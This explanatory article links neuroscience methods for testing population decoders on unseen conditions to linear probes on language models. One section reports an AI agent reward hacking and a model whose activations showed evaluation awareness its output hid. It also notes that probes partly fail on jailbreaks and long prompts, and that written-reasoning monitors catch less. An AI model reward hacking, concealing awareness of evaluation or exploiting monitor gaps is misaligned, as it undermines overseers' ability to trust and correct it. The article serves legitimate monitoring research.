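# Testing decoders on unseen conditions: what neural population recordings teach about probing AI models

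## Decoders, probes and the question of new conditions

A population decoder is a classifier, usually linear, that neuroscientists train to read a variable from the joint activity of many neurons. The variable might be the reward a monkey expects or the rule that currently applies. A probe is the same kind of classifier trained on the internal activations of an artificial network, such as a large language model. Researchers in both fields usually judge the classifier by its accuracy on examples left out of its training. A classifier can do almost perfectly on this test and still fail in conditions its training examples did not cover. Neuroscientists have tested for this failure since at least 2008. AI developers now need such tests too, because some of them have deployed probes on live traffic.

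### Activity as a point in space

The firing rates of three neurons over a fixed stretch of time can serve as coordinates, so the neurons' activity in that stretch is a point in three-dimensional space. For N neurons the space has N dimensions, and distances and angles work as they do in three. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, recorded 1,378 neurons in three brain areas of two monkeys and analysed each area's activity in this way, mostly over windows of 900 milliseconds.

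In their task, a monkey saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. For two of the images, a correct response earned a reward. The task had two contexts, each with its own rules for the four images, and the experimenters switched between them without warning. A condition is one combination of values for all the task's variables, such as context 1 with a reward and a button release. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions. A trial is one run through the task, and the monkeys repeated every condition many times. Because firing varies from trial to trial, the trials of one condition form a cloud of points, with the average activity for that condition at its centre.

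A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. As an article on the research site Transformer Circuits Thread describes, every layer takes its input from this list through a linear projection and adds its result back. Researchers call the list the residual stream, and most probes take their input from it. If a token's list holds N numbers, its values after a given layer are a point in N-dimensional space, just as N firing rates are.

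A linear classifier turns such a point into a yes or a no. It has one weight for each coordinate, multiplies each coordinate by its weight and adds up the products:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_Nx_N

If the score exceeds a threshold, the answer is yes. The points that score exactly at the threshold form a flat boundary, a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The weights form a vector at right angles to that boundary. Training means choosing the weights and threshold so that the answers fit a set of labelled examples.

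A flat boundary cannot separate every grouping of conditions. If four conditions sit at the corners of a square, a straight line can separate the left pair from the right pair, or the top pair from the bottom pair, but not one diagonal pair from the other. These three divisions are the balanced dichotomies of the four conditions, the ways of dividing them into two equal groups. Eight conditions have 35, because there are 70 ways to choose four of the eight and this counts each division twice, once for each group. Every balanced dichotomy defines a possible yes-or-no variable. In the monkeys' task, three of the 35 have obvious names (context, reward and action). Most of the others correspond to nothing an experimenter would think to ask about, but they show how well a decoder does on an arbitrary grouping. The count depends only on the number of conditions, so Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues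 (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, also had 35 in a quite different task built from two colours, two shapes and two widths.

Linear classifiers are still useful despite these limits, because a more powerful classifier may compute the answer from raw ingredients in the activity. Its success then reflects what the classifier can learn more than what the network represents. Bereska and Gavves (2024) give this warning about probes in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. They also discuss the hypothesis that networks commonly represent concepts as directions in activation space, in which case a linear probe is the right tool. The evidence for this hypothesis is broad but has exceptions, and an apparent exception sometimes results from the choice of variable. For example, researchers studying a network trained on the board game Othello at first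 needed a nonlinear probe to recover which squares held black pieces and which held white. A linear probe was enough once they trained it to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's.

### Held-out trials and held-out conditions

The standard way to score a decoder is to train it on some of the trials and measure how often it is right on the rest. Both sets contain every condition. The result is called ordinary decoding accuracy, and chance is 50 percent for a yes-or-no variable with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" trials.

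Suppose a grocer wants a decoder that tells whether a fruit is ripe from its redness and sugar, each measured on a scale from 0 to 10. All the labelled fruit are apples. A simple method is to use the difference between the ripe and unripe apples' averages on each measurement as its weight. In this invented example, the ripe apples average 6 points higher on redness and 4 points higher on sugar, so the weights are 6 and 4. The grocer sets the threshold at 50, halfway between the two groups' average weighted scores.

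| Typical fruit | Redness | Sugar | Score | Decoder's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe apple | 8 | 7 | 76 | ripe |
| Unripe apple | 2 | 3 | 24 | unripe |
| Ripe pear | 2 | 7 | 40 | unripe |
| Unripe pear | 1 | 3 | 18 | unripe |

The decoder does very well on apples it wasn't trained on, but it labels every pear "unripe" and is right half the time, which is chance. Testing it on more apples would not have revealed this problem, even if the grocer kept the training and test apples strictly separate. Redness and sugar rise together in apples, so the data can't show which of them ripeness depends on.

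The pear example also shows why the choice of performance measure matters. Ripe pears still score higher than unripe ones (40 against 18), so the weights still work and only the threshold is wrong. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure that ignores the threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. If individual pears stay close to the typical values, the decoder's AUROC on pears is about 1 while its accuracy is 50 percent. If the pears instead have a red blush that fades from 5 to 2 as they ripen, an unripe pear scores 42 and a ripe one 40. AUROC then falls to about 0.5 or below, and moving the threshold cannot help. Even in the first case, finding the right threshold takes some labelled pears, which the grocer does not have.

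Something similar can happen in a brain. Bernardi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which each condition sits at a random place in activity space, so the conditions of context 1 share only their label. With enough neurons and not too much noise, a linear decoder can still separate the two contexts. It will also do well on held-out trials, because each lands near the training trials of its own condition. But if the decoder is trained only on the rewarded conditions and tested on the unrewarded ones, the test points are equally likely to fall on either side of the boundary. Ordinary decoding accuracy can therefore be high even when the conditions share no code for the variable. Bernardi and colleagues introduced the term cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) for accuracy on conditions absent from training.

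The procedure itself is older. *Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015) reviewed brain-imaging studies that already used it, and illustrated it with a classifier trained on the brain activity of people looking at apples and bananas, then tested while the same people touched them. The procedure is also called cross-decoding or, in *Testing the generalization of neural representations* (Sandhaeger and Siegel, 2023), pattern generalization. One experiment in the 2015 review shows the dissociation very clearly. In 2008, Dinstein and colleagues scanned people while they made the gestures of rock, paper, scissors or watched them. In one region of the parietal cortex, classifiers could tell the three gestures apart when trained and tested on performed actions, and also when trained and tested on observed ones. A classifier trained on one kind of action and tested on the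 other did no better than chance. Kaplan and colleagues note that the region may contain two intermingled populations of neurons, one for performing and one for observing.

Testers decide what counts as a new condition, and they can easily choose one that is too similar to the training conditions. Kaplan and colleagues raise this problem about an experiment in which people were presented with tools and animals as spoken names, natural sounds, printed names and photographs. A classifier trained on any three of these formats could distinguish tools from animals in the fourth. But any three include something heard and something seen, so the classifier was never tested on a sense that was missing from its training data. The result is reasonable evidence that the classifier generalizes across formats, but only weak evidence that it generalizes across senses.

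### Probes at work in AI systems

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed public account of probes in a commercial product. The researchers wanted to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest probe is the linear classifier described above, which computes a weighted sum of the activations at each token, averages the sums over the prompt and compares the result with a threshold. This adds almost no computation, because the model has to compute its activations anyway. The best of the more complex probes performed about as well as classifiers made by prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The researchers also tried a combination in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the uncertain ones. It missed fewer attacks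 than the language model alone, while using that model less than 10 percent of the time. The work informed the deployment of misuse probes in the public versions of Gemini.

The same paper also reports where its probes failed on new conditions. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and training on long ones takes a lot of computing resources. New ways of combining the token scores fixed much of this problem, but jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) and conversations of several turns were only partly solved. Kramár and colleagues drew every test set from a different distribution than the training data, and they chose thresholds on validation data that also differed from the test sets. They gave the most weight to false alarms on harmless traffic, because these can far outnumber the attacks caught. If 100 requests in a million are malicious, a monitor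 with a good AUROC can still wrongly flag 1 percent of the innocent ones, which means about 10,000 false alarms to catch at most 100 attacks.

The interpretability company Goodfire reports in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that its probes detect in real time when an AI agent is reward hacking, or earning credit on a task by cheating. *Undercurrent* (2026) presents software for running probes inside the systems that serve language models to many users at once. These probes can cut off a response while the model is still producing it.

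Detecting deception is the more ambitious goal. A monitor that reads only a model's output has little evidence to use when that output is false but plausible. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that monitors with access to a model's internal representations could uncover knowledge the model does not express. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads the written reasoning can catch less. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring techniques that inspect a model's activations directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente,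 Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into text. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was under evaluation, although its output never mentioned this.

A lie probe needs labelled examples, and its builders can only label lies they can produce or recognise, such as false statements about geography or answers from a model told to lie. In deployment, they want to catch lies that nobody has labelled, possibly of a kind that nobody has thought of. A high score on held-out statements about geography measures performance only on that kind of lie, and some probes that score well there fail on other kinds. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says of monitoring techniques in general that many are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

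A decoder and a probe are mathematically the same object, but their data are less alike. Bernardi and colleagues designed all eight of their conditions, so they knew the full set and could hold out any of them, whereas nobody has a complete list of the conditions under which a language model might say something false. The questions are therefore which tests and warnings from neuroscience carry over to language models, and which depend on something that only brains or only laboratory tasks provide.

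## How generalization across conditions is measured

Whether a decoder generalizes to new conditions depends partly on which conditions the analyst holds out, how many they keep for training and what score they expect by chance. Bernardi and colleagues made these choices for their recordings by defining three measures and two null models. Later work, including work on language models, uses the same definitions or variants of them, and the variants can give quite different numbers for the same data.

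### Cross-condition generalization performance

Each of the 35 balanced dichotomies of the monkeys' eight conditions is a rule about context, reward and action. Six kinds of rule produce all of them, if a rule and its opposite count as one:

| Kind of rule | Example of a "yes" | Dichotomies |
|---|---|---|
| One variable | Context 1 | 3 |
| Majority of three | At least two of: context 1, reward, release | 4 |
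| Exclusive or of two variables | Context 1 or reward, but not both | 3 |
| Parity of three | One or all three of: context 1, reward, release | 1 |
| One variable selects another | Reward in context 1, release in context 2 | 12 |
| One variable with an exception | Context 1, with the answer reversed for rewarded releases | 12 |

To compute CCGP for context, an analyst puts the four conditions of context 1 on one side and the four of context 2 on the other. The analyst then trains a linear classifier on trials from three conditions on each side and tests it on trials from the remaining two. Any of the four conditions on each side can be left out, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 splits. CCGP is the average test accuracy over all 16. The same procedure gives a CCGP for each of the other 34 dichotomies.

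Bernardi and colleagues used a support vector machine, a linear classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points on both sides. They had not recorded all their neurons at once, so they built 10,000 artificial trials per condition, drawing each neuron's spike count separately from a random trial of that condition. They also put the neurons on a common scale by subtracting each neuron's mean count and dividing by its standard deviation. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) applies the same 16 splits to language models. Its data points are the model's internal activations at fixed places in the text of each trial, normally with 15 trials per condition.

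Bernardi and colleagues trained each decoder on three conditions per side. They could have used one or two, but they note that decoders typically generalize better when trained on more. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, train at a single setting of the other variables and test at all the remaining settings. With three variables, their decoder is trained on one pair of conditions and tested on three new pairs, whereas a decoder in the monkey study was trained on three pairs and tested on one. Both groups call the result CCGP, so a reader comparing two CCGP values needs to know how many conditions each decoder was trained on.

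The held-out conditions are new to the decoder but familiar to the monkeys. Bernardi and colleagues assume that generalization to these conditions is a good proxy for generalization to situations that are new to the animal, but they acknowledge that this assumption may fail if those situations are very different from the familiar ones.

### The parallelism score

CCGP measures whether a decoder transfers, while the parallelism score (PS) measures a geometric property that could explain why it does. When a monkey sees the same image in context 1 and in context 2, the arrow between the mean activity in those two conditions is a coding direction for context. If the noise is equal in all directions, a classifier trained on just these two conditions has its weights along that arrow. Another image gives another pair of conditions and perhaps a different arrow. If the two arrows are parallel, a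 boundary that separates one pair will probably separate the other pair too.

For a dichotomy of eight conditions, the analyst matches each of the four positive conditions with one of the four negative ones. If f(pᵢ) and f(nᵢ) are the mean activities of the two conditions in pair i, the pair's coding direction, scaled to length 1, is

uᵢ = (f(pᵢ) − f(nᵢ)) / |f(pᵢ) − f(nᵢ)|

The cosine of the angle between two of these unit vectors is their dot product, uᵢ · uⱼ. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Four vectors have six cosines between them, and the analyst averages the six. Four positive conditions can pair up with four negative ones in 4! = 24 ways, each with its own average, and PS is the largest of the 24:

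PS = max over pairings of (u₁·u₂ + u₁·u₃ + u₁·u₄ + u₂·u₃ + u₂·u₄ + u₃·u₄) / 6

Bernardi and colleagues took the maximum across pairings because they did not want to assume which pairing was right. When the variable is context, the arrows might line up better if conditions are matched by reward than by image, even though matching by image seems natural. They compare this to word vectors, in which the difference between "king" and "queen" is the same as the difference between "man" and "woman".

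PS is quick to compute because it requires no classifier, but the number of pairings grows rapidly with the number of conditions (16 conditions have 40,320 pairings). Taking the highest score across pairings also inflates the result. Randomly placed conditions tend to score a little above zero when the analyst keeps the best of 24 pairings, so a fair estimate of chance has to take the maximum in the same way. Alleman and colleagues avoid the search by fixing the pairing in advance, so that the two conditions in a pair differ only in the variable of interest.

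### Shattering dimensionality

Shattering dimensionality (SD) is ordinary decoding accuracy averaged over all the balanced dichotomies. Chance is 0.5 and the maximum is 1, so despite its name, SD is not a count of dimensions. If SD is high, a linear readout of the same neurons can produce many different groupings of the conditions, including ones not yet needed for any task.

A very orderly representation has a low SD. Suppose the eight mean activities sit at the corners of a cube, with one edge direction each for context, reward and action. All three variables then have parallel coding directions, but a flat boundary can separate only seven of the 35 dichotomies, namely the three single-variable rules and the four majority rules. To check whether their recordings had this structure, Bernardi and colleagues generated artificial data around the corners of a box and adjusted the lengths of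 its sides until CCGP for the three variables matched the real values. The recordings had a higher SD than the matched box in all three brain areas, so the monkeys' representations were not simply boxes.

### What counts as chance

Accuracy on a finite set of trials will deviate from 0.5 even without any signal. Bernardi and colleagues built two null models to estimate how far a score could deviate if the activity had no structure of the relevant kind. The two models remove different amounts of structure.

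In the shuffle, Bernardi and colleagues gave every trial a random condition label, separately for each neuron, while keeping the number of trials per condition the same. This preserves each neuron's overall distribution of firing rates and destroys nearly all other structure. If the real score is well outside the range of scores from shuffled data, the activity carries some information about the conditions. Shuffled data is the right comparison for ordinary decoding accuracy, and they also used it for PS.

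A shuffled-data baseline is too easy to beat for cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP). Real conditions usually differ from one another, and if the means of two held-out conditions are far apart, they can fall on the correct sides of a boundary by luck. Nearly all of their trials are then classified correctly. Shuffled data can't reproduce this because shuffling makes the responses for all eight conditions largely overlap.

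The geometric null model keeps the conditions' clouds of responses separate but arranges them at random. Bernardi and colleagues moved each condition's mean to a random position, drawn from a normal distribution with equal variance in all directions, and rescaled the positions to preserve the total variance of the means. They kept each condition's noise but rotated it by shuffling the neuron labels differently for each condition. A decoder can often still read context from such data, even though the four conditions in a context have nothing in common. A CCGP outside this model's range therefore can't be explained merely by the conditions being distinguishable. Bernardi and colleagues computed both null models and used whichever gave the wider range, with error bars of two standard deviations on either side of chance.

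They define a variable as being in an abstract format if its CCGP differs significantly from what randomly placed conditions would give. "Differs" has to mean "is higher", and the example below shows why.

Zeng and Wang use a simpler geometric null for language models. They shuffle the activation values in the same random order for every trial of a condition, and use a different order for each condition. This moves a condition's mean and noise in a single step. For ordinary decoding, they shuffle the labels instead.

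Bernardi and colleagues advise against using the 35 dichotomies as a null distribution to test whether context stands out from the other 34. The dichotomies all divide the same arrangement of points, and their labels overlap, so their scores are correlated. Comparing the scores shows which variables rank highest, but not how a less structured arrangement would have scored.

### Four arrangements of the same conditions

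Bernardi and colleagues illustrate the measures with three neurons and four conditions: two contexts, each with and without a reward. The random arrangement from the previous section has the highest possible SD because a flat boundary can separate any two of the points from the other two. However, its CCGP is at chance for every variable.

If the two conditions of each context are close together, the points form two clusters. A decoder for context trained on the rewarded conditions then also works on the unrewarded ones, and CCGP for context is at its maximum. However, a decoder can read only context. The difference between reward and no reward is too small to distinguish from the noise, so SD is close to chance.

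When four conditions form the corners of a square, context can vary along one pair of sides and reward along the other, and both variables have a high CCGP. The only balanced grouping that a linear decoder cannot separate is the diagonal one (the exclusive or), so SD stays below its maximum. If the sides of the square run parallel to the axes, each neuron responds to a single variable. If the square is rotated, neurons respond to both variables and the effects add up, which neuroscientists call linear mixed selectivity. A linear decoder does equally well on the rotated square, so CCGP does not depend on whether individual neurons are specialised.

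The distorted square has its corners pushed out of the plane. If they are pushed far enough, a flat boundary can also separate the diagonals, and SD reaches its maximum. CCGP still stays high for both variables. Bernardi and colleagues found in simulations that a surprisingly wide range of distortions gives both a high CCGP and a high SD, so although the two measures are in tension, there is no strict trade-off between them.

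### A worked example

Suppose context c and value v (reward or no reward) are each +1 or −1, and three neurons have the mean activity

(c, v, d·c·v)

Neuron 1 responds only to context and neuron 2 only to value. Neuron 3 responds to their combination, with activity d if c and v have the same sign and −d if their signs differ. Negative numbers mean activity below the neuron's average. Each neuron also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The number d sets the size of the distortion. At d = 0 the four means form a square, and at d = 1 they are all equally far apart, as random points in a high-dimensional space nearly are.

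*Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues, 2024) explains CCGP with the example of a decoder trained to tell triangles from circles on red stimuli and tested on blue ones. The equivalent here is to train a context decoder at v = +1 and test it at v = −1. The training means are (1, 1, d) for context +1 and (−1, 1, −d) for context −1. The grocer's method subtracts the second mean from the first, which gives the weights (2, 0, 2d), or (1, 0, d) after halving. The threshold is 0.

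At v = −1, the mean activity for context +1 is (1, −1, −d). Its score is

1·1 + 0·(−1) + d·(−d) = 1 − d²

and context −1 scores the exact opposite. The weighted sum also passes on the noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5·√(1 + d²). Dividing the score by this number gives the accuracy:

accuracy at the unseen value = Φ( 2(1 − d²) / √(1 + d²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. The other rows of the table follow in the same way.

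| | d = 0 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 | d = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context, decoder trained on all conditions | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Context at the unseen value | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Context, average over all four splits | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Exclusive or, decoder trained on all conditions | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |
| SD | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Cosine of the coding directions at v = +1 and v = −1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.38 |
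| PS for context | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary decoding accuracy, in the top row, is the same for every d because a decoder trained on all four conditions can rely on neuron 1 alone, and neuron 1 is equally good for every d. An analyst who looked only at this accuracy would miss that, across the four cases, the decoder trained at one value goes from almost perfect to almost always wrong. The case d = 1 resembles what Bernardi and colleagues found in one area of the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, where context could be decoded with an accuracy of about 0.9 but CCGP was at chance.

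The column for d = 0.5 gives the results for the distorted square. Transfer accuracy drops by seven points, but a decoder can now read the exclusive or with an accuracy of 0.84. The third dimension accounts for only 11 percent of the variance between the means, so an analysis that kept just the largest directions of variation might well drop it. With half the noise, accuracy on the exclusive or would rise to 0.98. Bernardi and colleagues note more generally that SD can be high even when a few dimensions describe the data well, provided the noise is small in the directions that matter.

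Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive formulas that cover this example. They write the mean activity as a sum of separate contributions: one that depends on context, one that depends on value and one that depends on the product of the two. If these are at right angles, the cosine between the two coding directions for context is

cos θ = (A² − B²) / (A² + B²)

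where A is the length of the context contribution and B the length of the interaction. In the example A = 1 and B = d. Yang and colleagues then work out how well the decoder transfers. If the two test means are a distance L apart, each lies L/2 from their midpoint. Measured along the decoder's own direction, that distance shrinks to (L/2)·cos θ. With noise of standard deviation σ along this direction, the accuracy is approximately

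Φ( L·cos θ / 2σ )

The cosine is therefore only one of three quantities that affect accuracy. At d = 0.5, even a cosine of 0.6 gives an accuracy of 0.91, because the contexts are far apart compared with the noise. Doubling the noise would lower the accuracy to 0.75 without changing the cosine.

### Below chance: the inverted decoder

At d = 1.5 the decoder is right on 8 percent of trials at the unseen value, far below chance. The activity there does distinguish the two contexts, but the decoder swaps them, so reversing its answers would give 92 percent. The interaction in neuron 3 now outweighs the plain response to context in neuron 1, so the coding direction turns by more than a right angle (about 113 degrees) when the value changes. This is an inverted decoder, meaning one that scores reliably below chance on new conditions because the variable's coding direction has reversed there. Chericoni,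 Diao and colleagues (2026) report accuracies of 0.32 and 0.26 in recordings from people and attribute them to an inverted decoding axis (*Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*).

Chericoni and colleagues treat such a result as a kind of generalization, since the two codes share an axis. Yang and colleagues use a stricter criterion, counting a variable as linearly represented only if the cosine is +1 and explicitly excluding −1. The stricter criterion suits anyone who wants to use a decoder in conditions without labels, because they can't tell when its answers need reversing. For the same reason, an abstract format requires a CCGP above the null range, not just outside it.

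A score below chance does not always mean that a meaningful code has flipped. Suppose the four conditions form a plain square, and a decoder for the exclusive-or (XOR) variable is trained on one condition from each class. It classifies the other two conditions correctly only 2 percent of the time. The positions of the four corners produce this low score, even though a decoder trained on all four conditions does no better than chance.

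PS does not detect the inversion of context. With value held fixed, the cosine at d = 1.5 is −0.38. But four conditions can be paired in two ways, and PS uses the pairing with the higher cosine. The other pairing matches context +1 at v = +1 with context −1 at v = −1, and the remaining two conditions with each other. The differences are (2, 2, 0) and (2, −2, 0), which are at right angles for any d. Their cosine is 0, which is higher than −0.38, so PS is 0. PS is also 0 at d = 1, where the decoder guesses at random. An analyst who wants to detect inversions should report the cosine for the pairing that holds the other variables fixed, as Alleman and colleagues do, or look at the transfer accuracy.

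CCGP has a similar weakness when averaged over every possible split. With one training condition per side, there are four splits for context. Two hold value fixed during training and give the accuracies in the table's second row. The other two train on a diagonal, for example context +1 at v = +1 against context −1 at v = −1. Context and value then always change together, like redness and sugar in the grocer's apples, so the decoder weights them equally. In both test conditions their contributions cancel, so the score is exactly 0 and the accuracy is 0.50 for every d. Averaging all four splits gives 0.74, 0.71, 0.50 and 0.29, which makes a perfect square appear to generalize only moderately and the inversion look much milder than it is.

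Training on more conditions removes this problem. If eight condition means sit at the corners of a cube and a support vector machine trains on three means per side, no split confounds context with another variable, and the classifier finds the correct direction in all 16 splits. This is a good reason to prefer the definition with three training conditions where the design allows it. In small designs, it is better to report the splits separately, partly because an average of 0.50 can come from some splits far above chance and others far below it.

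### Parallel directions without generalization

A high PS usually predicts a high CCGP, but Bernardi and colleagues list several ways the prediction can fail. The plain square (d = 0) makes them easy to see. It has a PS of 1 and a transfer accuracy of 0.98.

The test conditions may be closer together than the training conditions. Suppose the contexts stay at +1 and −1 on neuron 1 when v = +1, but move to +0.2 and −0.2 when v = −1. The coding directions for context are still parallel, so PS for context is still 1, but the accuracy of a decoder trained at v = +1 and tested at v = −1 falls to 0.66. No other decoder could do better there, because the difference between the contexts is too small relative to the noise. Training at v = −1 and testing at v = +1 would give 0.98 (if the decoder trains on the means), so transfer can be poor in one direction and excellent in the other. PS for value does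 drop, to 0.72, because the four points now form a trapezoid.

Noise can also tilt the decoder, because a classifier trained on noisy trials adapts to the shape of the noise. PS depends only on the means, so it doesn't measure this effect. If the noise in neurons 1 and 2 of the plain square has a correlation of 0.5, the best linear decoder for context at v = +1 has the weights (1, −0.5). It subtracts half of neuron 2's activity to cancel some of the noise that the neurons share, which raises its accuracy on the training conditions from 0.98 to 0.99. But neuron 2 also carries value, so every score goes up by 1 when v changes from +1 to −1. The mean of context +1 moves further onto the correct side of the threshold, while the mean of context −1 now lies exactly on it. Accuracy at the unseen value is 0.75, with practically all the errors in context −1. Bernardi and colleagues drew each neuron's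 spike counts from separately chosen trials, which removes such correlations, so their CCGP values can't be used to measure the correlations' effect in a living brain.

Even with well-behaved noise, a decoder can generalize poorly if the coding directions of different variables are not at right angles. For example, if context still moves the activity along (1, 0) but value moves it along (0.6, 0.8), about 53 degrees away, the means form a parallelogram and PS is 1 for both variables. A context decoder trained at v = +1 uses neuron 1 with a threshold of 0.6, halfway between its two training means. At v = −1, the means on neuron 1 are 0.4 and −1.6, both below the threshold. The decoder therefore assigns most of these trials to context −1, and its accuracy is 0.67.

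AUROC at v = −1 is above 0.99, so only the threshold is wrong, as with the grocer's first pears. The formula of Yang and colleagues would predict an accuracy of 0.98 here, because they first shift the test data to put the midpoint between the two test means at zero. Finding that midpoint requires labelled trials, or unlabelled trials in which the analyst knows both contexts are equally common.

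## Recordings showing that neurons mix variables

In the worked example, neuron 3 responded to the combination of context and value, which made it possible to decode the exclusive or but also spoiled the decoder's transfer to the unseen value. Real neurons often respond to combinations of variables too, especially in the prefrontal cortex. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, point out that when a monkey trains on one demanding task, about 40 percent of randomly sampled prefrontal neurons take part in it. If each neuron served only one task, two or three such tasks would occupy the whole area.

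### Pure, linear and nonlinear selectivity

Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, define three kinds of response using a stimulus S and a context C, each either 0 or 1. A neuron with pure selectivity responds to one variable, so its firing rate might equal C. A neuron with linear mixed selectivity has a rate that is a weighted sum of several variables, such as 1 − (S + C)/2. If no weighted sum reproduces the rate, the neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity. An example is a rate of 1 − S·C, which is zero only when S and C are both 1.

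Their example of a task that needs the nonlinear kind is a mouse that smells one of two unfamiliar fruits on another mouse's breath and then prefers that fruit. Let C be the fruit it smelled and S the fruit it finds. A downstream neuron that signals "avoid" has to fire when S and C differ, which is the exclusive or. Suppose this neuron works as a linear classifier of its inputs. If all its inputs have pure or linear mixed selectivity, its score has the form

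score = a + bS + cC

The scores of the two matching conditions then add up to 2a + b + c, and so do the scores of the two mismatches. Both mismatches therefore can't lie above the threshold while both matches lie below it, however many neurons of this type feed the readout. One nonlinear neuron is enough to solve the problem:

| S | C | Nonlinear neuron, 1 − S·C | Readout, S + C + 2(1 − S·C) | Avoid? |
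|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | no |

A threshold of 2.5 now gives the right answer every time.

Neurons can easily produce nonlinear mixing. A cell that sums a cue signal and a context signal responds only to the two together if neither alone brings it to its firing threshold. Units in artificial networks also sum their inputs and apply a nonlinear function, so Tye and colleagues consider mixing almost unavoidable in these networks when the inputs carry different signals.

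To classify a recorded neuron, researchers fit a regression that predicts its firing rate from the task variables, then add products of the variables and check whether the prediction improves. The classification depends on which variables they start with. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, give the example of a neuron that responds to both the size and the probability of a reward. It looks mixed, but it may be pure relative to the value of the action. The number of dimensions that the population's activity occupies doesn't depend on this choice of variables, which is one reason to measure it.

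### A memory task with 24 conditions

Fusi and his two coauthors draw heavily on a 2013 study they published with four others. Two monkeys saw an object on a screen and, after a short delay, a different object. They had to remember both objects and their order through a second delay. They were then tested on either recognition or recall, in blocks of 100 to 150 trials. In the recognition task, the monkeys watched another sequence and released a bar if it matched the one they remembered. In the recall task, they saw three objects at once and had to look at the two remembered ones in the right order. The first object was one of four and the second was one of the remaining three, so with two task types there were 24 conditions.

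The 2013 team analysed 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex. Most responded to at least one of the three variables, and many mixed them nonlinearly. One neuron responded mainly to objects A and D when they came second, but only in the recall task and only after object C.

To find out how many dimensions the 24 mean activities occupied, the team could not simply count the axes needed to describe them. Noise in the estimated means pushes the points off any plane they really lie in, so with enough neurons such a count always comes out at its maximum. The team counted what a linear readout could do instead. A readout can answer yes or no to each of the 24 conditions, which gives 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible classifications. The team estimated how many of these a linear classifier could carry out on held-out trials, where a classification that relies on accidents of noise fails.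 If the number is N, the dimensionality is

d = log₂ N

provided the classifier reads enough neurons. Unlike shattering dimensionality (SD), d really is a number of dimensions.

During the second delay, d rose as the classifier used more neurons and reached 24, the maximum. Simulated neurons with pure selectivity and the same level of noise gave fewer than 8 dimensions. This limit follows from an argument in Fusi and colleagues' review. A variable with k values adds at most k − 1 dimensions if neurons respond to it separately from other variables. The two objects therefore add at most 3 dimensions each, the task type adds at most 1, and the offset from the origin adds 1, for a total of at most 8. By the formula, 8 dimensions correspond to 256 classifications, while the 24 dimensions of the recorded activity correspond to almost 17 million.

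The figure of 24 involves some extrapolation. For populations larger than 237 neurons, the team created extra neurons by swapping the object labels of recorded ones. This assumes that further recordings would have found neurons with the same statistics but different preferred objects. The assumption is plausible, and the team checked that the procedure did not add artificial dimensions.

The team also tested whether a variable stays decodable when no single neuron shows it on average. For task type, they added noise to each neuron's activity so that its average response was the same in recall as in recognition, while preserving the differences between individual conditions. Early in the trial, decoding accuracy for task type fell to chance. It recovered as the monkeys saw more objects and the number of conditions grew, and it came closer to the original accuracy when the decoder read more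 neurons. Object identities also remained decodable after the same treatment. This is possible because a neuron can fire more in recall for one pair of objects and less for another, and these effects cancel in the average. A decoder that reads many such neurons can identify the condition, which determines the task type.

The treated data are a poor basis for generalization. Since the averages are equal, the differences between recall and recognition for the 12 pairs of objects add up to zero, so the difference for any one pair is exactly opposite to the sum of the other 11. A decoder that used the grocer's method on 11 pairs would point the wrong way on the twelfth. The untreated recordings also contained average differences between the tasks, so a decoder might have transferred better there. But the treated data show how well ordinary decoding can work even when the code is no help in a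 new condition.

The monkeys also made enough mistakes in the recall task to test whether dimensionality was related to behaviour, and 121 neurons had enough error trials for the comparison. On correct trials the dimensionality was close to 12, the maximum for the task's 12 conditions, and on error trials it was significantly lower. A decoder trained on correct trials identified both objects equally well on correct and error trials, so the monkeys had apparently not forgotten them. The drop in dimensionality remained when the team subtracted the linear part of each neuron's response, but when they subtracted the nonlinear part, dimensionality no longer differed significantly between correct and error trials.

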